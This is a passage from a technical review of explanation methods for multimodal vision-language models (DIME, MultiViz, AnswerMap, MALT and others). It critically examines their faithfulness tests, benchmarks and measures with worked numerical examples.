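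LIME divides an image into regions, or a text into words, and hides random selections of them. It records the score of the chosen answer each time. It then fits a linear formula to these scores, with one weight for each region or word. The formula is like FIxLIP's without the terms for pairs.

DIME applies LIME to one modality at a time and leaves the other unchanged. Two modalities and two parts of the model give four explanations:

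| | Weights for image regions | Weights for words |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate effects (g₁ + g₂)** | Support for the answer, averaged over questions | Support for the answer, averaged over pictures |
| **Interaction (g₁₂)** | Extra support with this question | Extra support with this picture |

In one example, LXMERT correctly answered "glass" when asked what a table was made of. The map of the image's separate effect highlighted a bottle, a wine glass and the table, because all of them make "glass" more likely whatever the question. The interaction map highlighted only the table. Plain LIME highlighted parts of the table and the bottle, which could suggest that the model had confused the two objects.

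In another example, the interaction map showed that the model had found the right object, a bat, but the model answered "glove" because the separate effect of the text was stronger. A single heatmap would not reveal this kind of mistake.

One of DIME's interaction maps has a weight for each image region, and the other has a weight for each word. Each weight is that region's or word's contribution to g₁₂. The maps don't show which word goes with which region, although Xue and colleagues list DIME under phrase-and-grid relevance. If the question is "is the cup next to the donut?", the words "cup" and "donut" and both objects may have high weights, but the maps don't link the word "cup" to the cup in the image.

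The split requires DIME to run the model many times. With 100 examples for the averages and 1,000 altered versions of an image, repeating the whole calculation for each version would take 10 million runs. Lyu and colleagues instead store the scores for all 100 × 100 combinations once. Altering one image changes only the 100 combinations that include it, so explaining that image takes another 100,000 runs. DIME also needs a continuous score for each answer. It failed on a model that gives only a single discrete answer, because small changes to the input rarely changed that answer.

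### Testing DIME

Lyu and colleagues first tested DIME on artificial data with known correct explanations. Each input had two vectors of ten random numbers, a and b, standing for the two modalities. The label depended on whether the sum of all 20 numbers plus the dot product a · b was positive. Each number's separate effect was therefore its own value, and the interaction consisted of the ten products aᵢbᵢ. The table shows the average correlations over 1,000 inputs.

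| Vector explained | Compared with | DIME, separate effects | DIME, interaction | Plain LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Its own values | 0.982 | 0.027 | 0.700 |
| a | The products | −0.001 | 0.960 | 0.627 |
| b | Its own values | 0.979 | −0.003 | 0.675 |
| b | The products | −0.003 | 0.947 | 0.654 |

DIME's explanations correlate at 0.95 to 0.98 with the right targets and hardly at all with the wrong ones. Plain LIME's correlations are lower, at 0.63 to 0.70, because it measures two quantities together. Replacing aᵢ with zero removes both aᵢ and aᵢbᵢ from the total. These have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so even a perfect measurement of their sum would have a correlation of only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each. LIME therefore measured the combined effect fairly well, and DIME's advantage is that it separates the two parts.

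A sum plus a dot product also fits the split unusually well. Real models may combine their inputs in less tidy ways. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used cross-modal methods can't distinguish spatial reasoning from a shortcut. A later section covers this result.

In the next test, Lyu and colleagues kept the picture and the answer to be explained but changed the question. They measured how much the image maps changed, using a distance that is 0 for maps with the same pattern and 1 for unrelated ones. The map of separate effects barely changed, by 0.005 for MDETR, which answers questions about the coloured shapes in CLEVR, and by 0.001 for LXMERT on photographs. The interaction map changed much more, by 0.295 for MDETR and 0.808 for LXMERT.

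The tiny distances are almost guaranteed, since the separate effect of the image is already an average over many questions, and replacing one question can't change it much. They mainly confirm that the averages are stable. A working method should produce the larger changes in the interaction maps, but a map of random numbers would also change.

In the last test, five annotators with some knowledge of machine learning judged whether each of 52 LXMERT answers came mainly from the text, the image, the interaction between them, or both separate effects and interaction. They judged each case first with plain LIME's maps and then again with DIME's. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect.

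Nobody knew the correct category for these answers, so the study can't show that the annotators' judgments became more accurate. DIME also sorts its maps into separate effects and interaction, which makes the annotators' task much easier even if the sorting is wrong. Annotators always saw DIME's maps second, so some of their extra confidence may have come from looking at the same case twice.

### MultiViz and second-order gradients

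MultiViz, by Liang and colleagues, combines several methods in one tool. It has four stages:

- *Unimodal importance* scores the units of each modality with LIME, gradients or Shapley values.
- *Cross-modal interactions* relates units of different modalities, using EMAP, DIME or a new method based on second-order gradients.
- *Multimodal representations* examines individual features, which are numbers in the network's last layer before the output. It shows which parts of the input activate a feature, and which other examples in the dataset activate it most.
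- *Multimodal prediction* approximates the output as a weighted sum of a small number of these features, and shows their weights.

The new method in the second stage does name pairs. A second-order gradient gives the rate at which a word's gradient itself changes with a pixel. For example, if

f = 2x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₁x₂

then the gradient for x₁ is 2 + 3x₂, and the gradient of this for x₂ is 3. The separate terms 2x₁ and 5x₂ have disappeared, and only the interaction is left.

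A user picks a word, such as "birds", and MultiViz computes the gradient for each entry of the word's vector. It adds these gradients into one number, then computes the gradient of that number for every pixel or region. In the published example, this highlights the birds in the picture. The result is one row of a cross-modal relevance table, and it takes far fewer runs than DIME. But adding the gradients can hide an interaction. If a pixel strengthens the effect of one entry by 2 and weakens the effect of another by 2, the sum is zero.

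Liang and colleagues also claim that second-order gradients are "necessary and sufficient" to recover cross-modal interactions. Half of this is true, because an additive function always has second-order gradients of zero between modalities. The other half fails for a very common component of neural networks, the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

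When each input is either 0 or 1, the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so its four-term interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But the function is constantly 0 where x₁ + x₂ is less than 1, and it is the simple sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 where x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, so its second-order gradient is zero in both areas. The interaction is concentrated on the line between them, where the gradient doesn't exist. The second-order gradient of a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs is also zero almost everywhere, no matter how strongly the network combines its inputs.

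Transformers also multiply numbers and use smooth functions, so their second-order gradients are usually not exactly zero, but these gradients can still be misleadingly small. Replacing ReLU(z) with the smooth curve ln(1 + e¹⁰ᶻ) / 10 gives a four-term interaction of about 0.86, while the second-order gradient at x₁ = x₂ = 1 is about 0.0005. If a smooth function's second-order gradient is zero for all inputs, the function is additive. MultiViz, however, computes the gradient only at the input it is explaining. So although a bright region on its map is evidence of an interaction at that input, a dark region isn't evidence that there is none. Liang and colleagues themselves warn that gradient-based explanations can be unfaithful.

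### Can people predict what the model will answer?

Liang and colleagues tested whether the stages of MultiViz help people understand a model by asking users to predict LXMERT's answers, correct or not, to questions about photographs. Each group of users had access to different stages.

| What users were shown | Correct predictions (%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unimodal importance | 55.0 | 0.39 |
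| The above and cross-modal interactions | 65.0 | 0.50 |
| The above and what activates the main features | 61.7 | 0.57 |
| The above and similar examples | 71.7 | 0.61 |
| All stages, including the feature weights | 81.7 | 0.86 |

Each group had only three users, who each judged 20 questions. The rise from 55.0% to 65.0% with cross-modal maps therefore amounts to six more correct predictions out of 60. The groups consisted of different people, so differences between those people could easily explain a gain of this size. The result for all stages is better supported, because a larger test with 100 questions gave 80%.

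Another group received only the similar examples and the feature weights, and predicted 71.7% of the answers correctly. So much of the improvement seems to come from the later stages, and less from the maps of the input. Similar examples may help because they make the answer easier to guess. If a feature responds to many pictures of blue objects, a user can guess "blue" without knowing how the model used the question. Good predictions therefore don't show that the interaction maps are faithful.

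MultiViz also led to the discovery of a bug that people could check independently. Liang and colleagues looked at the five features most active when LXMERT made mistakes, and annotators found that two were consistently related to questions about colour. LXMERT was right only 5.5% of the time when "blue" was either the correct answer or its own answer. The cause was a bug in a widely used version of the image-processing code, which swapped the red and blue channels of each picture. The analysis of individual features pointed to colour, whereas the maps had often shown the model connecting the right words and objects.

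## What do the two families share, and where do they overlap?

MultiViz can produce both a list of contributions and a row of cross-modal relevance for the same photograph, and the resulting pictures look much alike. Xue and colleagues list three common features of visual explanation methods: all assign numbers to the units they display, many show the numbers as a heatmap, and most methods for cross-modal relevance take the numbers from attention.

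The first feature still holds for the methods of 2025 and 2026, but the numbers now come from a wider range of sources. *AnswerMap* (2026) introduces a method that asks the model about parts of the picture. It cuts the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question appears there. If z_yes and z_no are the model's logits for the two answers, the strip's score is

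exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

A grid cell's score is its row's score times its column's score, so a row score of 0.9 and a column score of 0.8 give 0.72. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs, while hiding one cell at a time takes 65. AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also works with closed models that report them, such as GPT-6 Sol.

Heatmaps are still common, and Xue and colleagues give seven examples, including MuRel, FiLM and SLAN. But they were never universal. X-Pool draws bars, and VRANet prints numbers on the objects. A heatmap shows one number per location, which suits AnswerMap and TAM. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) applies TAM's word-by-word maps to paintings. A table of word-region pairs can be drawn as a heatmap only after someone picks a word or adds up the rows, and EMAP and InterSHAP don't produce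 maps.

The third feature, the use of attention, has weakened the most. It never separated the two families, because VRANet and InCrossMGs present attention as a measure of contribution, while HBI and DIME score cross-modal effects without it. The newer methods for pairs, such as FIxLIP and MultiSHAP, measure changes in the model's output instead.

Other recent methods combine attention with other quantities. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) introduce MALT, a method for models that describe videos with sound. These models compute their attention weights before choosing the next word, so the weights are the same for every candidate. MALT therefore multiplies each weight by the amount that the vector at that position adds to a particular word's logit per unit of weight. If two positions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their vectors add −1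 and 5 per unit, their contributions are −0.6 and 2.0, so the position with more attention lowers the word's logit.

### Choosing the unit

Every method depends on a choice of units, and that choice can create bright spots where there is nothing relevant in the image. Suppose a photograph has one donut in the top left corner and another in the bottom right. AnswerMap gets a "yes" for the top and bottom rows and for the left and right columns. Multiplying the row and column scores gives high scores to all four corners, including the two without a donut. A method that scored each cell directly would highlight only the two corners with donuts.

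Smaller units aren't always better either. *AnswerMap* also tests a combination of two coarse grids, one with three strips in each direction and one with five. Their boundaries fall in different places, so together they divide each side of the picture into seven pieces. They need 16 questions, as many as the 8 × 8 grid. The test measured how often the map scored the place the model pointed to above a random cell. On one set of object descriptions, the combined grids scored 0.853 and the 8 × 8 grid 0.824, where 0.5 is chance. Wider strips give the model more context for each "yes" or "no".

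### Choosing the output

The output being explained may be an answer's score, a similarity or a generated word. In Ky and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, it is a single letter, such as "B", so the scores for the question's words also reflect whatever connects that letter to its option. Shen explains the whole response, while the method in *Tracing the Evidence* lets a user choose a reasoning step, the answer or any other stretch of text.

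An explanation can also address either a word's score or its lead over another word. Suppose the donut's ring shape adds 3.0 to the score of "donut" and its pink icing adds 1.0. For "bagel", the shape adds 2.8 and the icing subtracts 0.5. A map for "donut" shows the shape as more important, but a map for "donut rather than bagel" shows the differences, which are 0.2 for the shape and 1.5 for the icing.

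MALT's results include a real example of this. For words that describe a sound, such as "crying", the text that the model MiniCPM-o 4.5 had already written supplied 35% of the total score and the video 20%. But when Cascone and colleagues compared each word with the runner-up, the video made the largest difference for 55% of the words and the earlier text for only 18%. The earlier text evidently supported both candidates about equally.

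### Choosing what counts as absent

Contribution often means a change from a state where the unit is missing, and no replacement is guaranteed to be neutral. If the question is whether a television is on, a black rectangle over the screen makes it look off, while a blurred screen might still look lit. The same region could therefore get a large score with one replacement and a small score with the other. The shape of the replacement also matters, as the comparison of PixelSHAP's masks showed.

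Silence causes the same problem for sound. When Cascone and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence, the logits of MiniCPM-o 4.5's sound words rose by 2.98 on average, although the sound's contribution in MALT fell by 2.01. A masking method would score the sound as counting against these words, but Cascone and colleagues conclude that silence isn't neutral for this model. Removing both sound and picture raised the median logit from 106.75 to 129.38, which supports their conclusion because a model is unlikely to have better evidence for its words without either input.

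One study can also define "absent" in two ways. Ky and colleagues compute integrated gradients, one kind of explanation, by comparing the picture with a black image. To test the explanations, they replace patches with heavily blurred ones, because black patches can make a model behave erratically. The explanation and its test therefore measure changes against different baselines.

AnswerMap reverses the usual procedure by removing everything except one strip. In the earlier example of two donuts, hiding either one changes nothing, but AnswerMap would show both as bright because each is enough for a "yes".

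### Choosing what to do with negative scores

A method can keep negative scores, set them to zero or ignore their signs. The table shows one of MALT's results under each choice, for the words that MiniCPM-o 2.6 used for the sources of sounds, such as "baby". The first column gives Cascone and colleagues' percentages, and the other two are calculated from it. "Other terms" are mainly constants in the model's attention layers and the influence of fixed text before the video.

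| Source | Signed (%) | Negatives set to zero (%) | Signs ignored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 23 | 18 | 15 |
| Sound | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Text written so far | −26 | 0 | 17 |
| Other terms | 88 | 70 | 58 |

The text written so far lowers the words' scores in the first column, has no effect in the second, and appears more important than the video in the third.

Tests of explanations involve this choice too. Belsare and colleagues measure how much of a map falls on a given set of objects, using absolute values. If the correct object has a score of 0.5 and a distractor has −0.5, half of the map falls on the distractor, the same share as if both scores were positive, even though the negative score correctly marks the distractor as evidence against the answer.

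### Adding up and rescaling

Programs that draw heatmaps often stretch the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

new score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose three regions of a photograph with a donut have scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and three regions of a photograph of an empty kitchen have scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 turns both into 0, 0.5 and 1, so the kitchen seems to contain a donut as clearly as the first photograph does.

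*AnswerMap* avoids this when it checks whether an object is present, because it uses the map's highest score before stretching. That score would be 0.9 for the first photograph and 0.03 for the kitchen. When it combines maps from several grids, however, it stretches each one first. A reader who wants to compare brightness between two pictures needs to know whether the maps were stretched.

Totals raise a related problem, because one modality usually has many more units than another. If 200 visual tokens contribute 0.01 each and one word contributes 0.5, the word looks far brighter, but the image's total is four times as large. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, video supplied 33% of the score for words such as "baby", and sound supplied 5%. But sound contributed more per thousand positions, at 0.94 compared with 0.64 for video. Dividing by the number of positions reversed the order of video and sound in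 eight of the nine models Cascone and colleagues tested. They warn that the average per position doesn't measure a modality's importance.

### Where the division blurs

Several methods would fit either family. MuRel's object scores depend on the question, so four questions about one photograph give a table with four rows. For one text, X-Pool's frame weights form a single row, which can equally be read as a visual map of the video.

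VRANet and X-Pool average visual units in nearly the same way, using attention weights that depend on the text, yet Xue and colleagues place them in different families. This may be because their tasks differ. VRANet produces an answer, whereas X-Pool produces a similarity between a text and a video, so whatever a frame contributes to X-Pool's output also contributes to a match.

A table of pairs can become a list through addition. Here is the earlier example of second-order attribution for CLIP, with its sums:

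| | Head | Donut patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.32 |
| "donut" | −0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The bottom row gives each patch's contribution to the joint effect of 0.64, and the last column gives each word's. But these sums don't determine the rest of the table. If both words had 0.12 for the head patch and 0.20 for the donut patch, all the sums would be the same, even though the model would not have matched either word to its object.

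Summing attention weights is less useful, because the result depends on which side supplies the queries. When the words supply the queries, summing their weights shows which patches received the most attention. When the patches do, each patch's weights sum to one, so the map is uniform. Xue and colleagues write that MMT's heatmaps, which cover both directions, show the important words and regions. That description would fit a contribution map equally well.

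AnswerMap belongs to both families for a different reason. Each of its scores relates a phrase to a strip of the image, which is cross-modal relevance, but its purpose is to show which part of the image an answer came from. To test this, *AnswerMap* greys out the eight highest-scoring of the 64 cells and asks the original question again. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, this changed 53.4% of Qwen3-VL 4B's correct answers, compared with 8.2% for eight random cells. The relevance scores therefore often identified areas that the answers depended on, even though the model computed them in separate runs, using different questions.

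Even text and visual contributions can be hard to separate. MALT assigns a contribution to the position where the model reads a vector, but the vector at an earlier word may contain information about the video. When Cascone and colleagues blacked out the video and kept the earlier words fixed, the contribution of those words rose in all nine models. This suggests that the words retained some information from the original video, and that part of the "text" score is indirectly visual.

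### Other ways to classify the methods

Other published classifications sort many of the same methods by different criteria. *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) sorts them by the part of the model under study, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) uses four separate dimensions. The table compares these two classifications with those from sources already introduced.

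| Source | Basis of the classification | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Form of the explanation, then the units with scores | Finding out what each number in a figure belongs to |
| Ky and colleagues | Technique and generation: classical, attention-based, or made for VLMs | Checking whether newer methods improve on adapted ones |
| Belsare and colleagues | Local heatmap or global score | Choosing a suitable test |
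| Rodis and colleagues | Number of modalities, processing stage, type of method | Finding a method for a given task and type of data |
| *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* | Type of model, origin of the technique, application | Finding techniques that researchers haven't yet tried on a type of model |
| *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* | Token, feature, neuron, layer or whole architecture | Locating a behaviour inside the model |
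| *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* | Intent, object, presentation, methodology | Keeping the display separate from the technique behind it |
| *AnswerMap* | What a cell's score measures | Interpreting a single heatmap |

Ky and colleagues separate methods that the 2023 survey would group together. Their benchmark requires scores for both image patches and words, so all eight of its methods would count as region-and-word contribution. Sorting the methods into three generations lets them ask whether those made for VLMs are better than older ones, which the next section covers. But the labels can make methods seem more different technically than they are. Grad-CAM is "classical" and LLaVA-CAM is "VLM-native", yet Ky and colleagues implement them the same way, except that they remove one smoothing step for Grad-CAM.

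Belsare and colleagues group DIME, MultiSHAP and the gradient method from MultiViz as local, and EMAP and InterSHAP as global. A tester can compare a local method's heatmap with the known positions of the relevant objects. The global methods give a single score with no position, so Belsare and colleagues instead check whether the score rises when a question involves more objects. Their classification also covers EMAP and InterSHAP, which do not fit among the survey's visual explanations.

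Rodis and colleagues use "local" differently in their review, calling an explanation local if it concerns one input and global if it concerns the model's overall behaviour. InterSHAP's single-input version is therefore local by their definition, but global by Belsare and colleagues' definition because it scores whole modalities.

The surveys organised around the model's internals cover techniques that fall outside both families. Linear probing, for instance, trains a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to test whether they contain a property such as colour. Causal tracing changes parts of the computation to find the layers that an answer depends on. Neither technique has to score any part of the input. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* divides such techniques into those adapted from language models and those designed for multimodal ones,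 which makes gaps easy to see. In 2025, for example, it listed extracting circuits (the connected parts of a network that carry out one task) as an open problem for multimodal models.

*AnswerMap* comes closest to answering a reader's question about what a cell's score in a heatmap means. It distinguishes four meanings: how much attention the cell received, how strongly it activates a word, whether the answer needs it, and whether it alone is enough to produce the answer. The last two can give completely different maps, as with the two donuts. The categories are still coarse. The first includes both plain attention and the gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues, although only the gradient-weighted method depends on the answer being explained.

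## How well do these explanations match what the model used?

A method designed to score what an answer depends on can still give its highest score to a region that had no effect on the answer. Researchers usually check for this with deletion and insertion tests, which come from 2018 work on image classifiers.

The deletion test hides the highest-scoring units first, while the insertion test starts with every unit hidden and reveals them in the same order. Each test's result is the average probability of the original answer over all steps (the area under the curve), so a good ranking gets a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

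Suppose a photograph has four regions, and the model gives "donut" a probability of 0.9 when the donut is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden. The other regions don't affect this probability.

| Position of the donut in the ranking | Deletion, after 0 to 4 regions | Average | Insertion, after 0 to 4 regions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 |
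| Last | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.26 |

Ky and colleagues subtract the deletion average from the insertion average, which gives 0.48 for the good ranking and −0.48 for the bad one.

Papers differ in the quantity they record at each step. Ky and colleagues use the probability of the whole answer, which in their tests is "Yes", "No" or a letter. *Tracing the Evidence* explains long responses and uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If hiding the donut lowers the probability of one word in a 100-token response from 0.9 to 0.001 and changes nothing else, this mean falls by about 7%. *DEX-AR* (2026) uses perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable, so a high deletion score is good there, unlike in most other papers.

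*Saliency-R1* (2026) rescales the log-likelihood so that a blank image scores 0 and the original image scores 1. This can amplify noise when the image barely changes the log-likelihood. For example, if the log-likelihood is −1.00 with the original image and −1.05 with a blank one, the rescaling multiplies every change by 20.

### When the text is enough

The model that answers "yellow" to any question about the colour of a banana may give that answer a probability of 0.9 whatever happens to the picture. Every ranking of the image regions then scores 0.9 on both the deletion and insertion tests. Ky and colleagues point out that in this situation even a perfect ranking gets a very poor deletion score, while a random one gets an excellent insertion score. In their example, the model is asked "Is there a tennis racket?", and hiding the region that people marked as the racket barely lowers the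 model's confidence.

The flat curve is still accurate, since the model gave the same answer without the racket, but it isn't evidence against the explanation. Inputs like this give every method the same score, so they make methods harder to tell apart without favouring any of them.

Ky and colleagues tested eight explanation methods and a random ranking on the models LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and a 2B version of InternVL. The questions came from RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, and from two multiple-choice collections, CVBench and MMStar. They ranked the nine entries once by hiding image patches and once by hiding words of the question. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation (τ) of −0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Nine entries form 36 pairs, so the tests agreed on the order of 17 pairs and disagreed on 19.

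Ky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy between image and text, but it could also arise because a method is better at scoring patches than words. For LLaVA-1.5 on CVBench, attention rollout did slightly better than the method of Chefer and colleagues when the test hid patches (0.065 against 0.032), and far worse when it hid words (−0.224 against 0.511). Both results could be right. A correlation over nine entries is also imprecise. Even the correlation of 0.50 on MMStar was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

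On the image test with Qwen2.5-VL, every method scored near zero on all three datasets, between −0.005 and 0.008. Redundant text may be the reason, but the setup also matters. *Tracing the Evidence* used a newer, larger Qwen model and explained whole responses instead of single letters, and it found a difference of 0.179 between AttnLRP's insertion and deletion scores on MMStar.

### The synergy measure

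Ky and colleagues propose to hide image and text units together and measure their interaction. For a share k of the highest-scoring units in each modality, they compute

S_del(k) = f(both parts hidden) − f(image part hidden) − f(text part hidden) + f(nothing hidden)

S_ins(k) = f(both parts shown) − f(image part shown) − f(text part shown) + f(nothing shown)

where f is the probability of the answer. In the second line, everything outside the named parts is hidden. They average each quantity over values of k from 0 to 1, then take the mean of the two averages and call it *synergistic faithfulness*. This is the four-term interaction from earlier sections, with the explanation's top patches as one unit and its top words as the other.

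The measure works as intended for a model that needs both the word "eating" and the donut to reach a score of 0.8. An explanation that ranks these two units first gets a result close to 0.8, and one that ranks them last gets close to 0. But for a model that needs only one of the two, the explanation that correctly ranks both first gets about −0.8, and the one that ranks them last again gets about 0. The measure therefore penalises correct explanations in the case that motivated it. It also gives a result of zero for every explanation of an additive model.

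A simpler remedy is to use only the first term of S_del. If the test hides the word and the donut together, the redundant model loses its answer at once, and the correct ranking gets the better deletion score. *Tracing the Evidence* runs such a joint test, with image and text tokens in one ranking. Testing both modalities together can change which method scores better. On MMStar, when the test altered only the image, AttnLRP's insertion score was 0.008 better than that of FlashTrace, which follows influence through a limited number of reasoning steps. When the test altered both image and text, AttnLRP's score was 0.025 worse.

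Ky and colleagues checked their measure against the Shapley interaction index on 200 examples. To make the index computable, they reduced each input to eight units: the top patches, the top words and six groups that mix the remaining patches and words. The rank correlation was 0.92, and their measure took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the index. This is good evidence that the measure approximates the interaction between the top patches and the top words. The correlation doesn't show whether a large interaction makes an explanation faithful.

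### Small differences between methods

The table gives the average synergy scores over the three models, with the standard deviation of the overall score.

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.13 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.14 |
| Chefer et al. | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 | 0.13 |
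| Input × gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.11 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.10 |

Even a random ranking scores above zero, because it also ends with the whole image and the whole question hidden or shown, and these usually interact. The useful measure is therefore the gain over random, which is 0.029 for AttnLRP and 0.008 for both TAM and LLaVA-CAM. Gains of this size are statistically reliable over thousands of test questions, but they are small compared with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14, so they give little guidance about which map to trust for a particular photograph.

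Part of the spread comes from differences between the models. On RePOPE, the random ranking scored 0.022 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.126 for InternVL. TAM scored 0.122 for InternVL, slightly less than random. For Qwen2.5-VL on MMStar, TAM and the method of Chefer and colleagues both scored 0.068, the same as random.

Ky and colleagues conclude that TAM and LLaVA-CAM, two methods designed for VLMs, respond too much to whatever stands out in a picture. In one example, the question is how many scarves there are, and both methods highlight a bright red mat on the ground. LLaVA-CAM also did poorly on the ordinary image test. On LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, its insertion score minus its deletion score was negative in five of six combinations of model and dataset, while rollout's was always positive.

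The comparison is less fair to TAM, because its raw map for a word such as "fork" can highlight a fork in the photograph, but the answer "B" has no matching object to highlight. AttnLRP was also at a disadvantage, because Ky and colleagues had to leave out its recommended rule for image encoders, which caused numerical errors. For integrated gradients, they used only 5 steps between the black image and the real one, while Moeller and colleagues used 50 for CLIP.

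### Agarwal's criteria

A test score is easier to judge if researchers first agree on what a good explanation must do. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, proposes three criteria:

- *Modality influence*: Suppose that replacing one modality with a neutral input changes the output by Δf and that modality's explanation by ΔE. There must be constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0 for which ΔE ≥ αΔf − β holds for every input.
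- *Synergistic faithfulness*: Keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should leave the output almost unchanged, and removing only those parts should change it substantially.
- *Unified stability*: A tiny change in one modality should have only a small effect on the explanations for that modality and for the others.

The criterion for modality influence excludes few explanations unless someone fixes the constants in advance. If the output is a probability, Δf is at most 1, so setting β = α makes the right-hand side zero or negative, and every explanation passes. The inequality also permits large changes in the explanation when the output hasn't changed, although Agarwal's text rules them out.

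Agarwal's synergistic faithfulness has the same name as Ky and colleagues' measure, but it alters one modality at a time. This gives it the same weakness as ordinary deletion, since removing the highlighted patches won't change an answer that the text already supports.

Agarwal illustrates instability with a photograph of a white dog beside a bicycle. A small change to the photograph left the model's caption the same, but "memes" now scored higher than "puppy" in a list of concepts meant to explain the caption. However, an explanation can easily be stable without being faithful, since a map that always highlights the centre of the picture is perfectly stable.

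### Two models with known reasoning

Agarwal also called for artificial tasks with known correct explanations, and co-authored one such benchmark, GridVQA-X. For this benchmark, Belsare and colleagues train the same architecture, MDETR, on two sets of pictures of coloured shapes. A typical question is "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?"

The spatial model's pictures also contain blue pentagons in the wrong places, so the model has to use the relation "left of". In the shortcut model's pictures, every blue pentagon is in the right place, so counting all of them always gives the correct answer. The shortcut model answered every question correctly on its own dataset but only 49% on the spatial one. On sparse pictures with two relations to check, its accuracy on one kind of counting question fell to 8%. It still answered all the questions without relations correctly, so it had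 evidently learned to match colours and shapes but not to use positions.

Belsare and colleagues compare the heatmaps by *relevance mass accuracy*, the share of a map's absolute scores that falls on the relevant objects (the pentagons to be counted and the red circle). MultiViz's accuracy was about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP's was 0.616 for the spatial model and 0.689 for the shortcut model, which they interpret as a structural preference for the shortcut.

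But each model was tested on its own dataset, which alone could explain the difference. Suppose three blue pentagons are left of the red circle, and a map highlights the circle and every blue pentagon equally. A shortcut picture has no other blue pentagons, so all of the map falls on relevant objects. If a spatial picture has two more blue pentagons to the right of the circle, only four of the six highlighted objects are relevant, and the result is 0.67. The same kind of map therefore scores higher on the shortcut dataset, whichever model it explains. A fairer comparison would give both models the same pictures and measure how much of each map falls on the pentagons to the right of the circle.

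The standard for a correct map is also open to dispute. Belsare and colleagues argue that changing an irrelevant object can't affect the right answer, so any score on such an object is an error. When the task is to count the blue pentagons to the left of the circle, removing one on the right leaves the answer unchanged, but moving it to the left raises the count. A model that counts correctly has to check the position of every blue pentagon, so some of its computation concerns those on the right.

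MultiViz's result is harder to excuse because the overlap between its highlighted areas and the relevant objects was mostly below 10%, compared with around 50% for MultiSHAP. Its maps were scattered fragments, and a viewer could not have told from them which model was using positions.

### Does more reasoning mean more interaction?

Belsare and colleagues expected the spatial model's EMAP and InterSHAP scores to rise as questions involved more relations. But on one kind of counting question, the EMAP score fell from 0.821 to 0.673 and the InterSHAP score from 0.921 to 0.629 as the number of relations rose from one to three. EMAP also attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction, which Belsare and colleagues call a hallucination.

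A high interaction score for the shortcut model may be correct, because matching words to objects is an interaction. For example, a model that scores the answer "3" as 1 when there are three shapes of the requested colour, and as 0 otherwise, has to match the colour word to the shapes.

| Score for "3" | 3 blue shapes, 1 red | 1 blue shape, 3 red | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How many blue shapes?" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
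| "How many red shapes?" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model ignores positions, but neither the question nor the picture alone gives any information about the answer. EMAP's additive version gives 0.5 in all four cases, so the difference between right and wrong answers comes entirely from the interaction between the question and the picture.

The interaction also doesn't have to grow with the number of relations. In the example it already accounts for all the variation, so a more complicated question can't increase its share. The share can even fall if the answers become easier to guess. With three relations, fewer positions satisfy the question, and for one set of sparse pictures in GridVQA-X the answer was "1" in 37.2% of cases. A model that always answered "1" would be right that often without combining the picture and the question. If EMAP's score reflects the accuracy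 lost when the interaction is removed, this could explain part of the decline.

The falling scores still matter to anyone using EMAP or InterSHAP to judge how complicated a model's reasoning is, since neither score tracked the number of relations. Changing "left" to "right" in the question would distinguish the two models more directly, because the spatial model's answer should change whenever the counts differ and the shortcut model's should not.

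### Editing chest X-rays

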